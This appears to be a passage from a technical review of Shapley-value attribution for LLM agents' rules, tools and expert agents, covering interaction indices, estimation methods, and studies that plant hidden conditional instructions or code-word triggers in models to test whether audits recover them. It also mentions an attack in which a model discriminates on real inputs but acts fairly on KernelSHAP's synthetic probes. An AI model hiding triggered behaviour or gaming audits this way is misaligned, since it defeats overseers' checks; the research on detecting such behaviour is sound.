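A negative interaction can mean redundancy, but *IMPACT-VLA* notes that it can also mean that one player suppresses the effect of another. If M and L each gave 0.5 alone but 0.3 together, perhaps because the experts contradict each other, the interaction would be -0.5. Deleting either rule would then improve the agent. To distinguish conflict from redundancy, one has to check the payoffs to see whether both rules together do worse than one of them alone.

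Leave-one-out scores take little computation and can warn of interactions between rules. When only two rules interact, the leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value is half the interaction. This difference is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$ for the redundant rules and $0.6 - 0.3 = +0.3$ for the rules that depend on each other. In a longer list of rules, a large difference still suggests an interaction but doesn't identify the other rule involved.

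The interaction can also depend on which other rules are present. Any two of the four interchangeable rules from domains A and B have an interaction of -1 if the other two are absent, and 0 if at least one of the others is present. An experimenter who removed only two of these rules from the full set would therefore find no interaction.

An interaction index averages over all these contexts. The Shapley interaction index gives each coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition the same weight. For this pair, the two indices are -1/3 and -1/4. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) writes both as special cases of one formula, which also covers groups of three or more players.

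Other indices divide the same joint effects differently. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several on a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". Its own index, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index all give their highest pair score to "blown" and "away". But the Shapley–Taylor index ranks "the" and "first" second, a pair that isn't among Faith-Shap's top 15 words and pairs. A strong interaction may therefore show up in any index, but the order of weaker ones depends on how the index is defined.

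Interactions also explain when adding up rule scores gives the wrong score for a domain. The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the players involved. If one rule from domain A and one from domain B produce a joint effect, each domain gets half, whether the players are rules or domains. If the effect needs one rule from A and two from B, B gets 2/3 when the players are rules and 1/2 when they are domains. Adding up rule scores and scoring domains directly can therefore disagree only if three or more rules interact.

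### Estimating interactions in language models

Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so recent methods try to find the few interactions that matter without testing each one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, although the positive sentiment comes from the combination. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so that it can decode a small number of strong interactions from the model's outputs. It can handle inputs of about 1,000 parts, but an input of 100 parts already takes about 20,000 model calls.

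In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls by about a factor of ten. They observed that when a combination of inputs matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Their method fits decision trees that predict the model's output from which inputs are present, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

Because the trees can be wrong, Thies and colleagues also estimate the interactions in the trees' prediction errors and add them as a correction. Their method had a lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method across 54 datasets. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, because with more players or larger groups it can add more noise than it removes.

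ProxySPEX's tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masked inputs, which for 50 rules would be roughly 560 to 2,260 subsets. That number is practical for an agent with short tasks. But the payoffs in those tests came from single model calls, such as the probability of a fixed text, and payoffs from whole agent runs are noisier. Estimating an interaction combines four payoffs, while estimating a marginal effect combines two, so the interaction estimate has twice the noise variance with the same number of runs per payoff.

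In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) built an agent with five optional components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Several are instructions in the prompt, so they resemble rules. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, answered HotpotQA questions that require facts from several articles. The payoff was the answer's overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu ran the agent with each of the 32 subsets of components and computed exact Shapley values, which ranged from 0.177 for tool use to -0.029 for planning.

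In the first run, reflection seemed to help or harm depending on its company:

| Components | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |

With tools present, the interaction between reasoning and reflection is 0.126 in the first run but 0.045 when averaged over ten runs, so the apparent synergy shrank by about two thirds.

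Liu also fitted two regressions to the 32 subsets. In cross-validation, a model with only separate effects explained 87% of the variance, while a model that added all pairwise terms explained 75%. Liu concludes that practitioners can assess the components independently. I read this result more narrowly because 32 data points are few for the pairwise model's 16 parameters. Tool use alone also separates subsets averaging 0.204 from subsets averaging 0.043, so a model can fit well while missing smaller interactions.

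### Expert agents as players

An expert agent, like those in XAgents, combines a domain's prompt, model and tools, so scoring the agent is another way to score the domain. One can do this by removing the agent, or by keeping it and changing its model or prompt. *Agents that Matter* compares how these choices affect the scores.

Its teams had four or five specialised agents running on GPT-5.4. Some teams also had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and writes the final answer. The researchers ran every subset on 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks: crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). An agent joins the coalition when the researchers change it, so its Shapley value is the average effect of that change on task success. A strongly negative score for removal therefore means that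 the team needs the agent.

| Change to the agent | Question that the score answers | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | How much does the team need this agent? | Success fell in 91% of cases |
| Replace its model with GPT-OSS-120B | Would this other model do the job as well? | Small effects, 46% of them positive |
| Give it an optimised prompt | How much does this new prompt help? | Success rose in 61% of cases |
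| Ask a judge model to imagine its removal | What does the judge expect to happen? | Larger effects than real removal |

The ranking of the agents depends on whether they are removed, given a new prompt, or switched to another model. In the programming teams, only the Coder can write the solution. Removing it lowered success by 0.62 to 0.64 in teams without an orchestrator, by far the largest effect of any worker, but giving it a new prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. The orchestrator had the most negative removal score in every team that had one, from -0.16 to -0.34, but switching it between the two models changed success by only -0.04 to +0.03.

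Using the judge model takes less computation than removal, but it is a poor substitute. On PlanCraft, 30 to 52% of its predictions were wrong, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was not consistently better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and prompting the judge to critique its own answer or vote over several attempts did not reliably help.

WorkBench also has two redundant agents among its five. They have the same role, handling customer records and email, and the second adds nothing once the first is present. In WorkBench teams of equal peers, the rank correlation between leave-one-out and the Shapley value for removal was only 0.10, against an average of 0.82 across all teams and benchmarks. The Owen value could have treated the two agents as a group, but the study only grouped agents into workers and orchestrator. Without an orchestrator, this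 grouping makes the Owen value identical to the Shapley value, so the study doesn't test grouping by domain.

### Choosing which prompt to change

*Agents that Matter* compared two ways to choose which agent in a team should get a new prompt, using 200 new tasks per benchmark. Choosing the agent that matters most when removed, as *HiveMind* does, produced an average success rate of 44.2%. Choosing by the measured effect of the new prompts produced 48 to 49%, with either leave-one-out or the Shapley value. On WorkBench, the gain from one new prompt was 4 points with the removal-based choice and 11 points with the prompt-based one.

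The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the prompt-based scores can be computed only once the new prompts exist. The researchers first had an automatic optimiser rewrite every agent's prompt, then measured the effect of each new prompt. These scores help a developer decide which rewrites to keep, but they can't show in advance which agent's prompt is worth rewriting.

Keeping only some of the new prompts can save tokens without hurting performance. On PlanCraft, three new prompts gave 44.2% success and used 25% fewer tokens than the full set, which gave 41.5%. On LiveCodeBench, two new prompts did about as well as four (69.8% and 69.3%) and used 16% fewer tokens.

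The choice of payoff affects the ranking of agents as much as the ranking of rules. The researchers also examined MDTeamGPT, a team of agents for medical consultations, by replacing each agent's model in turn with Qwen 3.5 27B. The ranking of agents by diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by performance on medical ethics questions. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.01, about one question in the sample of 100.

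Replacing the models of the three agents that seemed to harm the ethics score raised that score by 4 points without loss of accuracy. Removing the same three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so the problem was the agents' original models, not their roles, which were useful.

### A small case from financial auditing

*Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, by Slany, Amling and colleagues, applies a simpler score to a task modelled on financial audits. One agent predicts a company's yearly stock return from economic indicators, and another predicts the average return in the company's sector. Both report which indicators mattered. GPT-4o-mini then turns their results into a text for the auditor.

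After both agents had finished their work, the researchers scored each one by deleting its results from the model's input, generating the text again and measuring how much its meaning had changed (1 minus the similarity to the original text). Like any payoff based on similarity, this score measures how much the text changes without an agent's results but doesn't measure how much worse it gets.

Slany and colleagues tested this on the 100 companies with the highest returns in 2016, using five different instructions. Three asked for a comparison of the company and the sector, either neutral or focused on one of them, and two asked about only one. Deleting relevant results changed the text, but the sector agent generally scored lower than the company agent, and the scores only partly reflected an instruction to focus on the sector. They suggest that the wording of the task and correlations between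 the agents' results may distort the scores, and they call their experiments preliminary.

They also found that the two agents' scores don't add up to the effect of deleting both sets of results, which is normal for leave-one-out. Two agents have only four subsets, and the researchers had generated texts for all of them, so they could have computed exact Shapley values, which do add up, without further runs. They could also have used the same texts to compute the interaction, which would have given a first indication of whether the two agents' results overlap.

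## Testing whether the scores find what drives the output

A correctly computed score can still credit the wrong rule, because every score depends on the choice of players, payoff and baseline. Researchers have tested attribution scores by removing the highest-scoring players, by planting a known rule and checking whether the scores identify it, and by changing the activity inside the model.

### Removing the highest-scoring tool

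*AgentSHAP* treats an agent's tools as the players and uses a reply's similarity to the reply with all tools available as the payoff. Miriam Horovicz, who developed the method, tested it on GPT-4o-mini with tools such as a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. For each prompt, she separately removed the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tools, ran the agent again each time and measured how far the reply's similarity to the original fell. The average drop was 0.67 for the highest-scoring tool and 0.05 for the lowest.

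She also checked how often the highest score went to the tool that one would expect for the question, such as the calculator for a sum:

| Test | Tools | Prompts | Expected tool ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeated runs | 3 | 9 | 100% |
| Four unrelated tools added | 7 | 7 | 86% |
| Questions from three domains | 6 | Not stated | 86% |

With seven prompts, 86% means six correct, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to almost 100%. Guessing would be right one time in seven, so the scores contain some information. But the unrelated tools included a music player and a hotel booking service, which are easy to rule out for a question about arithmetic.

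The expected tool may not be the one that determined the answer. For "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98, although GPT-4o-mini can do this calculation without it. *AgentSHAP* doesn't report whether the replies without the calculator were wrong or only worded differently.

### Why the removal test is partly circular

The drop in similarity looks like independent evidence, but it is already part of the score. The reply with all tools has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the drop after removing tool $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. The Shapley formula includes the same difference with a weight of $1/n$:

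$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr] + \text{weighted effects in smaller coalitions}.$$

With three tools, this one comparison makes up a third of the weight, so high scores and large drops tend to go together by construction.

The test also can't show that Shapley values are better than leave-one-out. A leave-one-out score is the drop after removal, so ranking by it always puts the tool with the largest drop first and the one with the smallest last. Apart from noise between runs, no other ranking can produce a wider gap. The test can also count against a correct Shapley value when two tools are redundant, because removing either one barely changes the reply.

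A test that uses the same payoff as the scores also repeats that payoff's mistakes. *AgentSHAP* treats a drop in similarity to the original answer as a loss of quality, but removing the outdated returns deadline from the shop agent's rules lowers the similarity and makes the answer correct.

The test is enough for a developer who only wants to know which single removal would change the reply most, because it measures that directly. Supporting a broader claim about the scores requires testing them on tasks that were not used to compute them, and preferably with a different payoff too. Li and colleagues pruned their skills on new tasks, which is a stricter test than the one in SkillShapley, where the removal results came from the same runs as the scores.

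### Removing several players at once

Sarpong and Commey describe two common measures that extend the removal test. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's prediction drops when the highest-scoring players are removed, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only those players remain.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the players, which makes them easy to optimise. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a search that builds rankings one place at a time, trying each remaining player in the next place and keeping the few best partial rankings. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also presents ways to optimise removal-based measures and stresses that this is easy. A high comprehensiveness score shows that removing the top-ranked players is damaging, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

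*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also argues that removal tests may be unfair when different methods remove different amounts of information. A ranking that happens to put long rules first will have deleted more text at each step, so its drops may be larger for that reason alone.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions and those interventions produce the kind of input the model saw in training. Rules are more self-contained than words, so interventions on rules probably meet the second condition better.

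Removal tests can also disagree with other evidence about the same scores. Delaunay compared attribution methods on artificial notes about emergency patients, each with one or two sentences written to determine the urgency of the case. On a model with 0.8 billion parameters, KernelSHAP had slightly higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out (0.453 against 0.433). But 55% of the top words from leave-one-out were in the decisive sentences, against 48% for KernelSHAP. It's hard to say which result to trust, because the model may have relied on other words. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a rule so arbitrary that the model could not have learned it in training.

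### Planted conditions in the RuleSHAP study

Francesco Sovrano planted such rules in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, which first appeared in 2025 and in a revised version in 2026. He used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all of which are now old models. Each model explained between 4,179 and 10,544 topics from climate action, health and gender equality. Ordinary code checked each topic's properties and added an instruction to the system prompt if the topic met a condition. The conditions came in three levels of complexity:

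- Univariate: topics that score 4 or less out of 5 for how common they are get a one-sentence explanation, and all others get several paragraphs.
- Conjunctive: topics that score at most 2 for commonality and at least 3 for positivity get several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, the model must also use subjective, negative framing.
- Non-convex: topics that score 1, 3 or 5 for being interdisciplinary get convoluted language, while those that score 2 or 4 do not. No single threshold or range describes this condition. The conjunctive instructions remain in place as well.

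Each trigger in the study is a condition paired with the output measure it should affect. The 14 triggers are three univariate, five conjunctive and six non-convex pairs. They come from only three sets of instructions, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 separate rules would. The non-convex group also includes effects of the conjunctive instructions, such as longer explanations, so not every pair in it has a condition with gaps.

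SHAP and similar methods need numbers, so each model rated its own topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including commonality, positivity and controversy. Sovrano converted each explanation into seven numbers. Four measured its length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity, and the other three were ratings by a language model. The 11 properties were the players, and each of the seven numbers was a separate payoff.

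This set-up makes it difficult to evaluate a coalition. If only commonality and positivity are known, for example, SHAP requires the explanation of a topic that has those two scores and a baseline value just below the lowest observed score on the other nine properties. Nobody can write a topic with exactly these scores. Sovrano instead used the existing topic with the most similar scores, so the SHAP calculation needed no new model runs.

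The most similar topic may not be very similar. Eleven properties with five possible scores each allow about 49 million combinations, and no model had more than 10,544 topics. Some coalitions also call for a topic that is neither positive, negative, nor neutral. Sovrano found that the choice between equally close topics made little difference to the results. But that check doesn't measure how far away the closest topics are, and he claims no formal limit on the error.

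### What SHAP and RuleSHAP recovered

The study measures success by mean reciprocal rank. A ranking scores $1/r$ if its first correct item is in place $r$, or 0 if none of its first $k$ items is correct. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all triggers. For example, if the first correct item is in place 1 for one trigger, in place 2 for another, and not among the first $k$ for a third, the result is $(1 + \tfrac12 + 0)/3 = 0.5$. With $k = 1$, it is the share of triggers for which the top item is correct.

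With $k = 1$, plain SHAP scored 0.42 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model. The breakdown by complexity matches these averages only if the SHAP test used 12 pairs instead of 14, so the scores mean five and four correct out of 12. A random ranking would put a relevant property first 9% of the time if one of the 11 properties is relevant, and 18% of the time if two are. SHAP did better than chance, but its top property was irrelevant in more than half of the pairs.

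Results for the easiest condition varied widely between models. SHAP ranked commonality first on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, second on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth on the larger Llama model and seventh on the smaller one. The smaller Llama model also had the weakest statistical relationship between commonality and length. Perhaps it followed the instruction only loosely, so the planted condition had little effect for SHAP to detect.

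Given these results, the SHAP study in XAgents could have made the same kind of mistake, because its players were also labels from a language model. XAgents had no known causes to compare its SHAP values with, so such a mistake would have gone unnoticed.

SHAP ranks properties but doesn't produce rules. RuleFit, an older method, grows many decision trees, turns their branches into if-then rules and uses a regression to keep the rules that help predict the output. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, adds SHAP values to RuleFit so that properties with high values appear more often in the trees and the regression is less likely to discard rules that use them.

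| Condition | Plain SHAP: relevant property first | RuleFit: exact rule first | RuleSHAP: exact rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Conjunctive | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Non-convex | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Over all 14 pairs and five models, RuleSHAP scored 0.571 and RuleFit 0.314. A version of RuleSHAP that gives every property the same weight averaged only 0.18, which is the best evidence that SHAP itself contributed. So the SHAP values contained useful information, even though the top-ranked property was often wrong.

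RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit nearly disappears under a more lenient criterion. An exact match requires the right properties and thresholds, but a differently worded rule can apply to almost the same topics. Sovrano therefore also measured how well the top rule picked out the topics that met the planted condition. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. An auditor who only wants to know which topics are affected, rather than the exact wording of the hidden condition, therefore has little reason to prefer RuleSHAP.

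Both methods also return far too many rules. RuleSHAP extracted between 943 and 2,316 per model, and without an answer key an auditor wouldn't know which to believe. The method can only find conditions that involve properties listed in advance. Sovrano acknowledges both problems and recommends treating the extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" that still need targeted tests.

He also applied RuleSHAP to models without planted instructions. One extracted rule predicted subjective explanations for topics that were dense, uncommon and negative. Telling the smaller Llama model to write objectively about the 173 topics that matched the rule lowered its average subjectivity from 0.53 to 0.15. The instruction works on those topics, but this doesn't confirm that the listed properties caused the subjectivity, because the same instruction might work just as well on other topics.

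### Planted rules in newer models

Delaunay planted code words in medical notes to test decision models released in autumn 2026 and, unlike Sovrano, ran the models again on changed inputs. The full set has 86 cases and includes other rules besides the one with two interchangeable code words. The test takes as many top-ranked words as there are active code words and measures how many of them are correct:

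| When the rule applies | Evaluations | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note contains one code word | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, in capitals | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The note contains either of two words (both present) | 28 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| The note contains any of three words (all present) | 28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| The note contains both of two words | 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The note contains one word (a decoy also present) | 24 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

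KernelSHAP found every code word, including the redundant ones that leave-one-out missed. It did much better than plain SHAP did in Sovrano's study. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Delaunay got the payoffs by running the model on up to 512 versions of each note, and the models always return the same output for the same input.

The perfect scores cover only cases in which the model followed the planted rule, which the smallest model did 34% of the time and the three larger ones in this comparison did 88 to 94% of the time. Those rates imply about 529 usable evaluations, but the table contains 148, and the main text doesn't explain how Delaunay selected them. The test also relies on knowing how many code words to look for. A developer who doesn't know this number would see some credit go to other words, because the code words received only 76 to 88% of the positive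 credit.

The test scored words rather than whole rules, so the planted rule stayed in the prompt throughout. The scores therefore show which words activated the rule, but not which of several rules affected the output.

Delaunay also computed pairwise interactions to distinguish redundant code words from words that the rule needs together. With probability as the payoff, the interactions identified the right words and the right kind of interaction in 82% of cases with two redundant words, 57% with three, and 100% where both words were necessary. With log-odds as the payoff, the figures were 100%, 89% and 92%. Log-odds work better for redundant words because they still change measurably when the probability is already close to 1. When both words are necessary, log-odds can exaggerate tiny differences between probabilities near 0.

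A planted cause can be easier to find than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a language model must identify the step that made an agent fail. In one system, planting the error left no reasoning after the faulty step. Judges trained on the labels had apparently learned to look for this gap, because their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning there. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points. SHAP isn't trained on such labels, so it can't learn this shortcut. Still, a word like "velvet" in a medical note is an unusually clean cause, and finding it is only weak evidence that SHAP can find rules whose effects are small or spread across a long reply.

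*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) includes another benchmark, in which Qwen3.5-4B learns artificial routing rules through further training. The correct sources of an answer are therefore known, but they are training documents rather than rules in a prompt.

The artificial skills that Li and colleagues used to test SkillSV are closer to the problem of scoring an agent's rules, because the planted units were themselves the players. A developer can run a small version of this test on a real agent by adding one rule to end every reply with a certain reference code, a second with the same effect, and a third for a situation that never occurs. If the payoff is 1 when the code appears and 0 otherwise, the first two rules should score about 0.5 each and the third about 0. If they don't, the method is unlikely to do better with less obvious rules. Passing would at least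 show that the removal and scoring work as intended.

### Changing features inside the model

Researchers can test SHAP without deleting any text by experimenting on a model's internal activity. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, and short film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.

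To measure each feature's causal effect, the researchers increased its activity and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared these effects with the SHAP scores for 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The rank correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was 0.256 with a linear probe and 0.279 with a small neural network. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak, since a correlation of 0.256 accounts for less than 7% of the variation in the ranks. The sign of the score did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effect.

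The missing direction is less surprising than it seems. With a linear probe, averaging a feature's SHAP values over many reviews gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the probe, $\bar{x}_j$ its average activity in the evaluated reviews and $\mu_j$ its average in the sample that served as the baseline. Both samples came from the same collection, so the difference between them is mostly chance, and so is its sign. The probe's weights $w_j$ on their own had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. The averaging had removed information that the weights still contained.

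Scores for single reviews avoid this problem and did somewhat better. Among the features active in a given review, the scores' average correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. For the average scores, the correlations were -0.31 and -0.44. Signed SHAP values for a domain's membership degree would cancel out in the same way if averaged over many tasks.

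Agreement between methods was poor evidence of faithfulness. With the neural network as the probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but all three correlated much more weakly with the measured effects. Two attribution methods that rank an agent's rules alike may therefore both be wrong in the same way.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of texts so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. They measured how often a feature that had changed scored higher than one that had not, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.79 when they added a phrase such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word, but 0.52 when they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, and that each change is too small to detect.

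This study is only indirect evidence about scores for rules, because it involves no agent or rules. The researchers scored internal features of a small, old model that reads one-sentence reviews. The SHAP scores also explain the probe's output, whereas the researchers measured effects in GPT-2 itself, so part of the mismatch may come from differences between the probe and GPT-2. The XAgents study may have the same problem, but experiments that remove rules and rerun the agent do not.

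Internal experiments can also follow up on a rule that SHAP has suggested. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, used RuleSHAP to propose conditions under which a model gets arithmetic right, such as the result lying between 175 and 200. They then neutralised single neurons (here, individual values in a layer's output) by setting each to a baseline, such as its average, to find those that affected the model's answers. For each such neuron, they extracted a new rule that predicts which answers will change.

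Across arithmetic and a second task, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, they found 1,749 neurons that mattered. Neutralising all the neurons found for arithmetic turned at least 97.6% of the eligible correct answers into wrong ones. But only 399 of the 1,749 neurons, or 23%, had a rule that predicted their effects well on new examples. The rest also mattered, but no rule reliably described when. The approach also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't usually give to customers who build agents on their models.

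## What a correctly computed score does not show

More runs reduce the noise in a score, and planted rules can reveal mistakes in the set-up. But even when every payoff is known exactly, a developer can draw the wrong conclusion from a Shapley value, because it combines many different effects into one number. Most well-known objections to SHAP concern the features of predictive models. Some no longer apply when the players are rules that an experimenter actually removes, but others still apply in full.

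### Two rules that cancel out

Suppose a shop's agent has to quote prices in francs from a supplier's list in dollars. Rule A tells it to convert each price when it reads the list, and rule B tells it to convert each price when it writes the quote. With neither rule, the quote is in dollars and therefore wrong. With either rule alone, it is right. With both, the agent converts twice and the quote is wrong again. If a correct quote has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, then

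$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[v(\{A\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})] = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(0-1) = 0,$$

and the same calculation gives 0 for B. A rule about fonts that never affects the quote would also score 0. The null-player axiom guarantees a zero for every rule without an effect, but it doesn't guarantee that every rule with a zero has no effect. More runs would only confirm the zeros.

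This limit applies fully to removal experiments. A developer who deleted both conversion rules as useless would still get wrong quotes, while deleting just one would fix the agent. The problem is already visible in the runs used to compute the scores, where A's marginal effects range from -1 to 1 and the font rule's are always 0. Leave-one-out also detects it, giving each conversion rule a score of -1, and an interaction index would too. Publishing the smallest and largest marginal effect next to each score would take no extra runs.

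Researchers do misread zeros in this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials whose players were eligibility criteria, the rules about who may take part. The researchers in that study took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

"No effect" can mean several things, according to *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026). A feature may leave a model's output unchanged whatever its value, be statistically unrelated to the outcome, add nothing to the best achievable prediction, or make no difference when someone intervenes on it. A feature can have no effect in one of these senses and still have an effect in another. If an experimenter switched A and B on and off at random, each half of the time, the quote would be right in half of the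 runs with A and in half of the runs without it. A would be statistically unrelated to success, but switching it on or off would change the result every time.

### Marginal and conditional baselines

SHAP needs payoffs for coalitions in which only some features are known, and there are two common ways to fill in the others. A marginal baseline draws their values from the data regardless of the known features, while a conditional baseline draws only values that occur together with the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional baseline but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the features were independent.

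When features are correlated, the choice can decide whether an unused feature gets credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model of two features that ignores one of them. In XAgents terms, imagine a predictor whose output equals the label for "Entertainment and Media" (1 for High, 0 for Low) and which ignores the label for "Arts and Design". In the data, the two labels are always equal, and both are High in half of the tasks. For a task where both are High, the payoffs and scores are:

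| | Marginal baseline | Conditional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with no label known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff with Entertainment known | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff with Arts known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payoff with both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of Entertainment | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of Arts | 0 | 0.25 |

With the conditional baseline, learning the Arts label also reveals the Entertainment label, so the Arts label gets half the credit even though the predictor never uses it. Janzing and colleagues therefore prefer the marginal baseline. They want to know how the output responds when someone changes an input, and changing one input of a program leaves its other inputs unchanged.

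But a marginal baseline also produces combinations that never occur, such as a task with High for Entertainment and Low for Arts. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that the scores depend on the model's output for such inputs, which it has learned little about. They cite an attack in which a model discriminates against a protected group on realistic inputs but behaves fairly on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so its scores look fair.

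Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the conditional baseline requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and its scores change when someone adds a copy of a feature. For example, suppose a model returns 1 only if two independent features, A and B, are both 1, and each is 1 half of the time. When both are 1, each scores 0.375. If someone adds an exact copy of B as a third feature, A's score rises to 0.417 and B and its copy score 0.167 each, even though the model's output on every real input stays the same.

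Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective", while *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal ones can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, which seems the most sensible answer. Someone explaining a credit decision needs to know which inputs the model uses. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease may want every informative gene to receive a share of the attribution, including genes the model ignores.

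An experimenter who removes rules and reruns the agent does not have to settle any of this. The experimenter decides which rules are present, so there is no natural correlation between them to account for, and each payoff comes from a real run. Janzing and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention, and a rule that never affects the payoff scores exactly 0. The problem of unusual inputs remains, because some of the prompts have most of their rules missing.

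The choice of baseline does matter for XAgents, whose players are correlated labels. It would also matter for a developer who tried to run the agent fewer times by fitting a predictor to ordinary usage logs. An agent that retrieves rules by similarity often retrieves related rules together, so its logs contain few cases that can be used to estimate each rule's separate effect.

### Small changes to an input

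A SHAP value compares a feature's actual value with a baseline that may be far away, but people often want to know what a small change would do. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output reaches its maximum of 2, so the feature scores 2, but any change in $x$ would lower the output. Someone who saw only the score might wrongly conclude that a higher $x$ would be better.

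Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP is. Completeness is the same condition as Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem has three further conditions:

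- The feature takes continuous values in a neighbourhood of its actual value.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in the given way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Now suppose a user wants to tell from the scores which of two behaviours the model has in that neighbourhood, for instance whether its output rises or falls with the feature. Call the test's worst-case success rate on models with one behaviour its specificity, and its worst-case success rate on models with the other its sensitivity. Under these conditions,

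$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - E[f(X)]$. Suppose $x$ is 0.1, the baseline is uniform between -1 and 1, and the neighbourhood runs from -0.1 to 0.3. One model is constant at 0 in the neighbourhood but averages -1.25 over the remaining 80% of the range. Its overall average is -1, so the feature scores 1 even though small changes to it don't affect the output. Another model equals the input minus 0.1 in the neighbourhood and averages 0 elsewhere. Its feature scores 0 even though every small change affects the output. Adjusting a model far from $x$ can therefore produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near $x$.

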